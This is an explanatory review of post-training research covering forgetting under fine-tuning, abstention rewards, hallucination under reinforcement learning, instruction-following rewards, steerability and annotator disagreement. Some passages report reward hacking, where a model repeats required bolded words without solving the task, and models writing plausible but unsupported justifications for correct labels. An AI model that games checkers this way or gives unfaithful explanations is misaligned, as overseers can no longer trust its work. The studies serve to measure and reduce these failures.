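A model trained on new facts could lose ones it already knew because it has learned to answer even when it doesn't know, or because storing the new facts damages the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations, mainly with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. They trained it on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93% within two passes through the training data, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

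The researchers then invented up to a million locations and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely, but accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points with a million invented names and by no more than 4 with a million codes. A habit of answering can't explain the difference, because in both cases the model had practised answering questions about places it had never heard of.

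They then mixed code fragments into the invented names to vary the resemblance gradually. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the loss was 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two mixtures, and 10.3 for pure invented names. The loss was larger when the base model's internal representations of the names were more similar to those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Suppose the network represents each place by a vector $k$ and each possible answer by a vector $u$, and scores an answer by how well the stored associations link the two. One training step on a new fact with answer $a$ then changes the score of answer $y$ for an old place by

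$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar{u}\rangle\cdot\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Milan in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. A random code barely overlaps with Milan, so it does little harm. The formula predicts which facts suffer most but not how many the model will lose.

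This account also fits the weaker damage that Gekhman and colleagues saw on unfamiliar types of question, where we would expect less overlap. It is compatible with Kang and colleagues' findings, because SFT on unknown facts can both damage stored facts and teach the model to invent answers where it has none.

The paper's main remedy is self-distillation. The model trains for one pass on known facts, and a copy of it is frozen. The model then continues training on everything, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy's output probabilities. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well. If the new facts are not needed, a developer can instead train only the attention layers, which pass information between words. A model trained this way learned the task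 but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from the instruction dataset Alpaca. Accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. A language model acting as judge preferred the self-distilled model's answers 52.3% of the time, the ordinary SFT model's 50.5% and the attention-only model's 47.2%.

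Self-distillation is still SFT, but its penalty closely resembles the KL penalty in RLHF. When an RLHF model has forgotten less than an SFT model, the KL penalty, rather than the reward, may explain part of the difference.

### The same algorithm with two rewards

Changing the reward while keeping the algorithm gives an equally direct test of the other half of Schulman's claim. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model that had already been through post-training, on questions from CRAG, a factual question set. Their algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a question and scores each one against the group:

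$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The right-or-wrong reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-valued reward, which defines the TruthRL method, is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so $A_i$ is zero for both and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-valued reward, the mean reward is −0.5, so "I don't know" gets an $A_i$ of 1 and the wrong answer gets −1. If the group also contains several right answers, the mean rises above zero and training discourages abstaining. Training therefore pushes the model towards abstaining on a question only when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones.

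The table gives averages over four question sets, which the model answered without any documents to consult. The prompt always told the model to say "I don't know" if it was unsure.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 62% |
| SFT on the right answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 75% |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 63% |
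| GRPO, three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 40% |

As Schulman feared, SFT on the right answers eliminated abstention, and the model also got fewer questions right. But reinforcement learning with the right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention too, and raised the share of wrong answers by 10 points. With the three-valued reward, the same algorithm cut wrong answers by about 33 points from the untrained level, while right answers fell by one point. The model became much better at choosing which questions to attempt, without learning more facts.

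When the model could consult retrieved documents, the right-or-wrong reward reduced wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7% instead of increasing them, and raised right answers from 37.7% to 52.2%, although abstention still disappeared. An extra attempt is more likely to succeed when the retrieved documents may contain the answer. The three-valued reward again produced far fewer wrong answers (18.8%), with 44.4% right.

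Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns $a$, answering pays on average only when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG with documents, the results were:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
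| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

From the first row to the second, wrong answers fell by 7.5 points and right answers hardly fell. From the second row to the third, right answers fell more than wrong ones, as we would expect if the extra abstentions were on questions the model had a better than even chance of answering correctly. The model's behaviour therefore followed the threshold rule quite well. The coefficient β of the KL penalty was only 0.001, so the penalty did little to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

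The reward also requires accurate grading. In most runs, Llama 3.3 70B compared each answer with a reference answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule, the model being trained abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. A rule that rejects correct answers because of their wording presumably makes the average reward for answering lower than the reward for abstaining.

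TruthRL helped larger models less. With documents, it reduced wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% for the 8B model, but only from 28.6% to 21.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. The same reward may therefore help a current frontier model less than it helped the 8B model.

### False steps behind right answers

Li and Ng (2025) argue in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that rewarding the final answer, regardless of how the model reached it, makes reasoning models hallucinate more. They compared released models on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, which they scored the same way, and on HaluEval-QA, where a model picks the true answer from two candidates. Higher scores are better on all three.

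| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 38.2 | 48.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base after FSPO | 58.4 | 83.0 | 52.0 |

DeepSeek-R1, which went through large-scale reinforcement learning, scored 8 to 19 points below DeepSeek-V3, which did not. The gap between the two Qwen chat models is larger, at 27 to 30 points, even though R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had no such reinforcement learning and was instead trained by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. The comparison shows that long reasoning often goes with more hallucination, but it can't establish that reinforcement learning is the cause.

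The very low scores also need careful interpretation. Random guessing on HaluEval-QA would score 50%, so lack of knowledge alone does not explain a score of 11.6%. Many of the model's outputs may have failed for another reason, such as never stating a clear choice.

Li and Ng also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from false steps in its reasoning.

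They offer a theory of how a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one could cause this. If the model is right with probability $p$, most samples carry no signal when $p$ is small, and the variance of the training signal relative to its squared mean is $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 when $p$ is 50% and 99 when $p$ is 1%. The model must also keep trying varied answers to find a right one, which produces more false statements. And a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal, because every sample earns zero. A weak or missing signal explains why reinforcement learning may fail to correct an error, but not why it would create new ones. Only the need for variety predicts an increase, but in Tülu 3 the model's first-token entropy fell during every stage of post-training.

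Their remedy, FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation), adds a reward for the reasoning. A separate model compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average score to the reward for the answer. A right answer whose reasoning has two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted, earns 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1.25. FSPO also reverses the training signal for false sentences in successful answers, making them less likely, and for true sentences in failed answers, making them more likely.

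Li and Ng used FSPO to train models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The Qwen base model gained 12 to 35 points on the three hallucination tests, and its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 35.7 to 75.5. These gains combine the effects of reinforcement learning and FSPO's new reward. A fairer comparison is with GRPO, trained on the same data but rewarded only for final answers. FSPO scored higher than GRPO on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA throughout training. Increasing the number of factual questions to 4,000 or 8,000 did not improve HaluEval-QA results further. FSPO also needs a trustworthy text to check each sentence against, which many questions lack.

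### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations first

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta on skipping SFT, which can teach models bad habits. The models read a post and a moderation policy, reason about them, and decide whether the post breaks the policy. The experiment compared GRPO applied directly to a base model with GRPO applied after SFT, and tracked two kinds of error in the reasoning: failure to follow the instructions, and false statements about the supplied material (closed-domain hallucination).

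Without SFT, the model became much worse at following instructions and wrote unstructured, off-topic text. When SFT came first, its reasoning stayed orderly but contained more false statements. Liu, Lu and colleagues say the model wrote plausible arguments for the correct label, but the policy did not support those arguments. The closed-domain result resembles InstructGPT's, where PPO increased hallucination after SFT had reduced it.

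In this comparison, models trained only with reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat the label accuracy of SFT models trained on tens of thousands. The reward mostly checked the label, so a model can become accurate at the task while its explanations get worse.

Answer length also complicates measurement here. When training rewarded only the label, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Measured factual errors fell, but Liu, Lu and colleagues attribute this largely to the model making fewer statements that could be wrong. They then added rewards for format, length and reasoning quality (judged against a rubric). For one 8B model, the label F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.61, though the confidence intervals overlap and F1 does not measure hallucination.

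In one reinforcement learning study and one SFT study, the value of a training example depended on what the model already knew. Liu, Lu and colleagues sampled six answers to each training example and kept the 61 examples on which the answers disagreed. Reinforcement learning on those 61 gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. Under GRPO, a right-or-wrong reward gives no training signal when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, so most of the learning comes from examples with mixed answers. Gekhman and colleagues likewise got their best SFT results from facts that the model knew only some of the time.

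### SFT and reinforcement learning under the same rule

Neither half of Schulman's claim holds in general. SFT that trained models to answer "I don't know" about facts they didn't know reduced wrong answers, and reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward made models stop abstaining. It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning does better than SFT when both methods take account of what the model knows.

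Wei and colleagues tested enough variants to get close to an answer. Their SFT baseline uses "I don't know" as the target for unknown questions, defined as those with no right answer in 256 samples. They applied the same rule to DPO and to one version of GRPO. The DPO pairs favour "I don't know" over a wrong answer on unknown questions, and a right answer over a wrong one on the rest. The GRPO reward is 1 for abstaining on unknown questions or answering the others correctly, and −1 for everything else. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with documents, averaged over the four question sets.

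| Training | When abstaining earns credit | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None of 256 samples is right | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| DPO | None of 256 samples is right | 41.0 | 51.1 | 7.9 |
| GRPO | None of 256 samples is right | 50.0 | 38.3 | 11.7 |
| GRPO (TruthRL) | Wrong answers outnumber right ones | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

With the same rule, models trained with the three methods abstained at similar rates. GRPO gave about 10 points more correct answers than SFT and 10 points fewer wrong ones. Switching GRPO to the three-valued reward lowered wrong answers by another 19.5 points and correct answers by 5.6 points. In this sequence, about a third of the reduction in wrong answers came from the algorithm and two thirds from the reward. A different order might give a different split.

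DPO's weak result suggests that training on the model's latest answers matters. Wei and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the preference pairs from those answers before each new round of DPO. Wrong answers fell to 31.7% by the third round but rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

The SFT baseline also abstained on questions the model could have answered. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it abstained 91% of the time and got 2.4% right, although the model had got 83% right before this training. TruthRL got 84.6% right and rarely abstained. Part of the SFT baseline's drop came from training on answers without reasoning, because ordinary SFT without any "I don't know" targets also fell to 16.3%. SFT on the model's own reasoning kept the GSM8K score at 79.5%, but it still got 53.5% of the factual questions wrong, so missing reasoning in the demonstrations doesn't explain all of GRPO's advantage.

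These four rows don't involve human preferences, because reference answers determined what counted as right. Wei and colleagues also included a separate RLHF baseline. Without documents, it gave fewer right answers than the untrained model (20.7% compared with 32.1%) and more wrong ones (57.8% compared with 53.1%). With documents, it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the untrained model. RLHF therefore had no consistent effect on hallucination, even for one model.

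The comparison still lacks an important baseline, SFT with the same abstention threshold as the three-valued reward, which favours abstaining whenever the model is wrong more often than right. The 256-sample rule counts a question as known if the model gets it right even once in 256 attempts, so SFT trains the model to answer some questions it would nearly always get wrong. The missing baseline would instead use "I don't know" as the target for every question the model gets wrong in more than half of its samples. If that closed most of the gap between SFT and TruthRL, much of TruthRL's advantage would be due to data curation.

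## Experiments on what makes a model easier or harder to steer

Raters should agree on whether an answer meets a length limit. But when a user asks for a particular viewpoint, the best answer may be one that most raters would reject if the model gave it by default. Training on majority preferences could therefore make a model better at following constraints but worse at adopting a requested viewpoint.

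### Rewards that a program can check

IFEval, the usual test of constraint following, contains only 25 kinds of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that most models had overfitted to them. The paper introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

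The team wrote another 29 kinds of constraint for training, none of which appear in IFBench. They added these and IFEval's constraints to prompts from the Tülu 3 demonstrations, then trained with GRPO. A program checks each constraint, and the reward is the sum of the results, so an answer that meets three of five constraints gets a higher reward than one that meets two. The table shows Tülu 3 8B at its ordinary training stages, along with a version that received this GRPO training after DPO.

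| Model | IFEval | IFBench (unseen constraints) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO, then constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

Another experiment started directly from the SFT model and compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts, constraints and checking programs. For DPO, the team used answers from five models, pairing one that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. DPO reached 76.9 on IFEval and 25.2 on IFBench, while GRPO reached 85.8 and 28.6. Over the SFT scores in the table, GRPO gained about 13 points on IFEval's familiar constraints and 8 on IFBench's unseen ones, and DPO gained 4 to 5 on each. These gains are approximate because the paper specifies strict scoring for this experiment but doesn't specify the scoring used in the table.

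The improvement carries over to unseen constraints, and GRPO and DPO can each produce more than half of it. GRPO scored 3.4 points higher than DPO on IFBench when both started from the SFT model, and 1.3 points higher when both started from the DPO model. Two GRPO runs from that DPO model differed by 14 points, scoring 30.6 in the comparison with DPO and 44.6 with the main recipe. Differences in scoring may explain part of this gap, but the prompts probably matter too. DPO needs a correct answer for each pair, so the comparison left out every prompt that none of the five models could satisfy. Of the prompts that models fully satisfied, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five.

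Harder and more varied prompts seem to help. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. The model also generalised poorly from one range of numbers to another. When trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20, it did worse than a model trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range alone, or better.

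Pyatkin and colleagues note that the same programs could select demonstrations for SFT, but they didn't test this. The gain over SFT therefore mixes the effect of reinforcement learning with the effect of many thousands of constraint prompts that the SFT model never saw.

Models can learn this skill without demonstrations. Starting from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, with no SFT or preference data, constraint training reached 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench. The higher IFBench score may come from reasoning, because the base models learned to reason before answering and could write up to 10,240 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the models that had already been post-trained. But the training hardly produced an assistant, since a Qwen 2.5 base model trained the same way scored 53.7 on IFBench but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on GSM8K.

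The reward also has a loophole, because the programs check whether the answer meets the constraints but not whether it is good. One overtrained model received a word problem about a flower shop, along with a list of words to include and a number of phrases to highlight. It repeated the required words in bold and never solved the problem. In the table, constraint training lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points.

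Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a reward model trained on preferences. An answer that met constraints earned an extra point if the reward model also scored it highly, and lost half a point if not. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, leaving about a quarter of the original gain on unseen constraints. The team calls the loss slight, which describes the IFEval score (86.1) better than the IFBench score. The run also used different training settings, so the added reward may not have caused all of the loss.

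### Language models and experts as checkers

*VerIF* (2025) uses programs to check some constraints on an answer, and a language model to judge those that no simple program can check, such as a friendly tone. It also tests what happens when either part is missing.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and a judge model | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Judge model only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 59.0 |
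| Programs and a different judge model | 76.9 | 71.0 |

The last row replaces QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. This lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points, almost as much as removing the programs did. The quality of AI feedback can therefore matter about as much for constraint following as having exact checks. Training covered five kinds of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style), and the model also improved on most of the other kinds in IFEval.

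Experts could contribute by writing the rubrics that a judge model applies. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), people annotated the benchmark of complex, multi-turn instructions, but the training method generates its own rubrics, trains a model to check answers against them, and uses that model's verdicts as the reward. An improvement from this method would show that rubrics make a useful reward, not that experts write better ones. Testing the experts' contribution would take two training runs on the same prompts, one with expert-written rubrics and one with generated rubrics.

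### Training on one side of a disagreement

To test perspective steering, Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of a disagreement and then asked them to take the other. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students reviewed. Each question offers two reasonable actions at opposite ends of one of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. For example, planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open reflect different attitudes to uncertainty. The other dimensions concern authority, individualism, competition, long-term thinking and indulgence.

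The team trained twelve copies of a model, one towards each end of each dimension. They did this with SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and with RLHF on Llama 3.1. Each run used only 219 to 254 questions, usually for three passes with the two actions in both orders. The team held out all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics.

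A model's default is the action it chooses when the prompt requests no perspective. In the steering test, the model receives a prompt that describes one side as a principle, with an instruction to decide by that principle even if it would otherwise recommend something else. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows the instruction for both sides. In a recognition test, the model then has to identify which action expresses a given principle, again for both sides. A model that guessed would pass either test about 25% of the time.

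The table shows Llama 3.1's averages on questions it had not seen. For the free-text rows, the model answered in its own words and GPT-5.6 Luna rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the trained or requested side.

| Measure | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable questions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
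| Recognised questions | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-text steering | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

(The default starts at the midpoint because the averages combine runs towards opposite sides.)

The share of steerable questions fell to 27% within 48 training updates. It ended at 1% on work and family questions too, so the model had learned to favour a value in general, not just memorised answers.

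Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures came with recognition failures. They interpret this to mean that models fail more often because they can't tell which answer fits the request than because they refuse to give it. But both final scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that always picks the side it was trained on would fail the recognition test for the other side even if it still understood the difference, so the test may partly measure a tendency to choose one kind of answer.

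Training reduced steerability much less in free-text answers. When the model was asked to argue for the side that training had opposed, its score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which still leans towards the requested side. All the training used multiple-choice questions, and steerability fell most in that format. In an ordinary chat, a user would probably find the model less willing to argue the other side but still able to.

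### Weaker penalties and divided annotators

With DPO, the default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every penalty strength (β), but the model lost much more steerability when the penalty was weaker. At β = 2, it could still set that default aside on request for more than 80% of questions, compared with fewer than 25% at β = 0.05. (The β values here are the inverse of the paper's.)

The RLHF results are harder to interpret because β affected steerability in opposite ways on multiple-choice questions and in free text. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell during training at every β, and it fell faster with a weaker penalty (lower β). The model's default was on the trained side for 52% of questions at β = 0.2 and 92% at β = 0.001. In free text, the default also moved further with a weaker penalty, but steerability ended higher, at 5.38 with β = 0.001 compared with 4.31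 with β = 0.1. Dierking and colleagues conclude that the loss of steerability in free text depended on how long they trained, not on β.

The penalty calculation may be part of the reason. The reward and the penalty were applied to the model's probabilities for the two listed actions, rescaled to add up to 1, rather than to sampled answers. This penalty doesn't stop the model from moving probability to text outside the two actions. The model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of at least 91% before training, but only 13% after training at β = 0.1. Ordinary RLHF would penalise such a large change, so these runs are a poor guide to how its KL penalty affects steerability.

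To simulate disagreement among annotators, the team flipped the labels on 25% or 45% of the training questions before fitting the reward model. At β = 0.001, the default was on the trained side for 92% of questions when no labels were flipped, 93% when 25% were flipped and 70% when 45% were flipped.

A 25% minority made no difference because the reward model had not learned the minority view, which left nothing for reinforcement learning to suppress. Each question had one label, and the reward model learned a general preference for the more common side. In every such run, it scored that side higher on at least 92% of training questions, including many labelled the other way. Real minorities don't disagree at random, however, so a reward model might learn which kinds of question they disagree on.

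### Repairing the loss with different questions

The Llama 3.1 models that one-sided SFT had made almost unsteerable became steerable again after training on recognition questions about both sides. Steerability rose to 95%, above its starting level, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions (last column of the earlier table).

The training that made the model less steerable and the training that reversed this used the same algorithm and the same underlying decisions. Only the instructions and target answers changed, so this is a result about data curation. The model learned to ignore the requested perspective from one-sided examples, then learned to use it again from examples where the correct answer depended on it. Adding recognition questions to the original training might prevent the loss of steerability entirely, but Dierking and colleagues did not test this.

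They warn that recognition prompts and steering prompts have similar wording, so the model may have transferred a skill between two closely related tasks. The repair also weakened the default in some of the twelve runs, and in one of them only 35% of answers stayed on the trained side.

In a smaller SFT experiment with survey questions, a loss of recognition can't explain the loss of steerability. The team trained models towards the majority answers of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, using questions on which the two groups disagreed. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised both again, to about 65%.

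### From one-sided training to released models

These figures don't measure how much a commercial pipeline reduces steerability. In each run, every training example concerned the same value, the same side always won except where labels were flipped, and no example asked for the opposite view. A commercial pipeline combines many objectives and values, and it can include requests to adopt a role or follow a system prompt. GPT-4.1 mini had already been through such a pipeline and was highly steerable before the one-sided training began. The team also ran each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much they would vary by chance.

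Comparisons of released models suggest that ordinary post-training does reduce steerability somewhat. According to Dierking and colleagues, *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, ICLR 2026) found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. This evidence is more realistic, but it combines the effects of every post-training stage. Some of the tasks also ask a model to imitate a person after seeing a few of that person's answers. Base models learn to continue patterns, so they may have an advantage on these tasks that would disappear if the request were a plain instruction.

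The change may also reverse direction during training. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025; also summarised by Dierking and colleagues) found that when prompts contradicted facts a model had memorised, the model's reliance on the prompt first rose and then fell during instruction tuning. Comparing only the base and final models would miss the early improvement, and stopping sooner might preserve some of it.

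### Building a control channel in pretraining

Post-training may also be a late stage at which to make a model steerable. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate the problem with a model that has learned from both Wikipedia and Reddit. If $f$ is the source and $c$ is the text so far, the probability of the next token $x$ is

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_f p(x\mid c,f)\,p(f\mid c)$$

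The model has to infer the source from the text, so anyone who writes a few Reddit-like sentences can push it towards Reddit's style. If the developer supplies $f$ separately, the text no longer determines which style the model uses.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, with such a channel. For each stretch of pretraining text, the channel described what was coming next, using 844 groups of features extracted from another language model's activations. The model could read the channel but not write to it. After pretraining, the researchers could use the channel to request a concept, and a judge model scored how strongly the concept appeared in the answer, from 0 to 2. These tests cover concepts in general, so they measure more than the ability to argue for a viewpoint.

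The main comparison is with Pythia-2.8B, an existing model of similar size. Mancelle-3B's SFT data included 140 million tokens of synthetic conversations that demonstrate steering, which the main Pythia baseline lacked, so Castillo and colleagues trained two more versions of Pythia on those conversations. One of them, which received the concept as an instruction in its prompt, steered more strongly than Mancelle-3B when nobody was trying to interfere, although Castillo and colleagues note that the comparison favoured this version of Pythia. Suitable SFT data were therefore enough to produce strong steering without any change to pretraining.

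Pretraining made a larger difference to robustness. The researchers trained an attacking model to write additions to a user's request that would remove the concept from the answer. It succeeded for 21 of 47 concepts on the prompt-steered Pythia, but only 2 of 37 on Mancelle-3B. Pythia's pretraining also differed in its data and length, so the control channel may not account for the whole difference. A stricter test compared two models of about 400 million parameters that had the same data and training recipe, but only one of which had the channel. After several kinds of attack, that model kept concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50, while the other scored at most 0.83.

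The channel has drawbacks. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the main Pythia baseline. The team attributes the lower score to repeating a small pretraining set almost ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computing power as the pretraining. The channel also gives little protection against an attacker who can change the model's internal activations directly.

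### Steering through prompts and through activations

Researchers can also steer a model by changing its internal activations instead of its prompt, and results from the two methods can disagree. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in the words "honest" and "dishonest" to train a small adapter that changes how a model processes its input. Setting the adapter to +1 or −1 should push the model in opposite directions. He tested it on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty often conflicts with another value.

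OLMo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute, could be steered with the adapter but not with prompts. The adapter moved the model's score for honest choices from 0.0 to 0.6 in one direction and to −0.2 in the other. With prompts, the score was −0.4 whether the model was told to be honest or dishonest, compared with 0.3 without either prompt.

Clark applied his method to OLMo 3 after each stage of training, using the checkpoints that the Allen Institute publishes. His score rises when answers change as intended, and falls when they change in the wrong direction or when answers to unrelated questions change.

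| Checkpoint | Instruct branch | Think branch |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| DPO | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Final, after reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 6.4 |

Clark suggests that safety training makes a model harder to steer while training on reasoning preserves steerability, but the scores are too small to support much of this claim. The same method scored 31.2 on Gemma 3 1B, and its results typically varied by 5 to 7 points between random seeds, about as much as the whole range in the table. The two branches also differ in far more than their safety data. The base model scored zero, although Sorensen and colleagues found base models easier to steer through the prompt.

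## Experts, crowdworkers and AI models as annotators

In the steering experiments, researchers simulated disagreement by flipping labels at random. Real annotators disagree for reasons, and those reasons determine whether hiring experts would help. Changing the annotators may change the labels, which may change the reward model and then the chat model, and the effect can disappear at any of these steps. To measure what annotators contribute to a chat model's behaviour, researchers have to compare the resulting chat models, but most studies of annotators stop at the labels or the reward model.

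### Why annotators disagree

In MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, two experts and two crowdworkers compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that in 39% of these pairs, annotators preferred opposite answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Agreement was only 0.268 on a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

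That figure pools all four annotators, so it does not show whether the experts agreed with each other more than with the crowdworkers. The term "expert" is also loose here, because the project used annotators' degrees to determine their expertise, according to Zhang and colleagues, and a degree in one field does not make someone an expert in another.

Carelessness alone could produce a high rate of split pairs, even if all annotators wanted the same things. If each of four annotators independently picked the worse answer 12% of the time, they would split on about 40% of pairs. Three of the researchers therefore read split pairs from MultiPref and from HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and recorded one or more causes for each.

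| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Expertise gives an annotator no special authority over most of these causes of disagreement. A chemist knows more chemistry than a crowdworker but is no better placed to say how long an answer should be. Expert knowledge would help most with errors, which contributed to 14% to 24% of the disagreements. That range could understate the value of expertise, though, because the study covered only pairs on which annotators disagreed. If all four annotators missed the same false statement, the pair counted as agreement.

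Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on these labels. On HelpSteer2, one model separated the two answers' scores almost as widely when annotators were strongly divided (1.34 points) as when they agreed (1.57 points). A reward model that predicted both the average opinion and the spread was better at recognising contested pairs in MultiPref and just as accurate at predicting annotators' choices.

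Disagreement can also improve a reward model if training makes use of it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on MultiPref to score two answers further apart when the four annotators agreed. This raised scores on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 points over ordinary training, and matched the ordinary result with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' own statements of how strongly they felt added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Having several people judge the same pair therefore provides information that a single label would not, whoever those people are. The language experiments tested only the reward models, so they don't show whether a chat model trained with them would behave differently.

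### Specialists in HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to a finished chat model. Its dataset has 40,476 comparisons in four subsets. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science and mathematics (STEM) subset, work experience in software engineering for the code subset, and fluency in the language for the multilingual subset. The general subset had lower entry requirements. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero. They could search the web but not use language models.

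The reported agreement is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.890, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair of answers, they kept the three judgements closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if even those three differed by more than 2 points. If five annotators give −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, the filter keeps 2, 2 and 3 and discards the judgements of the two who preferred the other answer.

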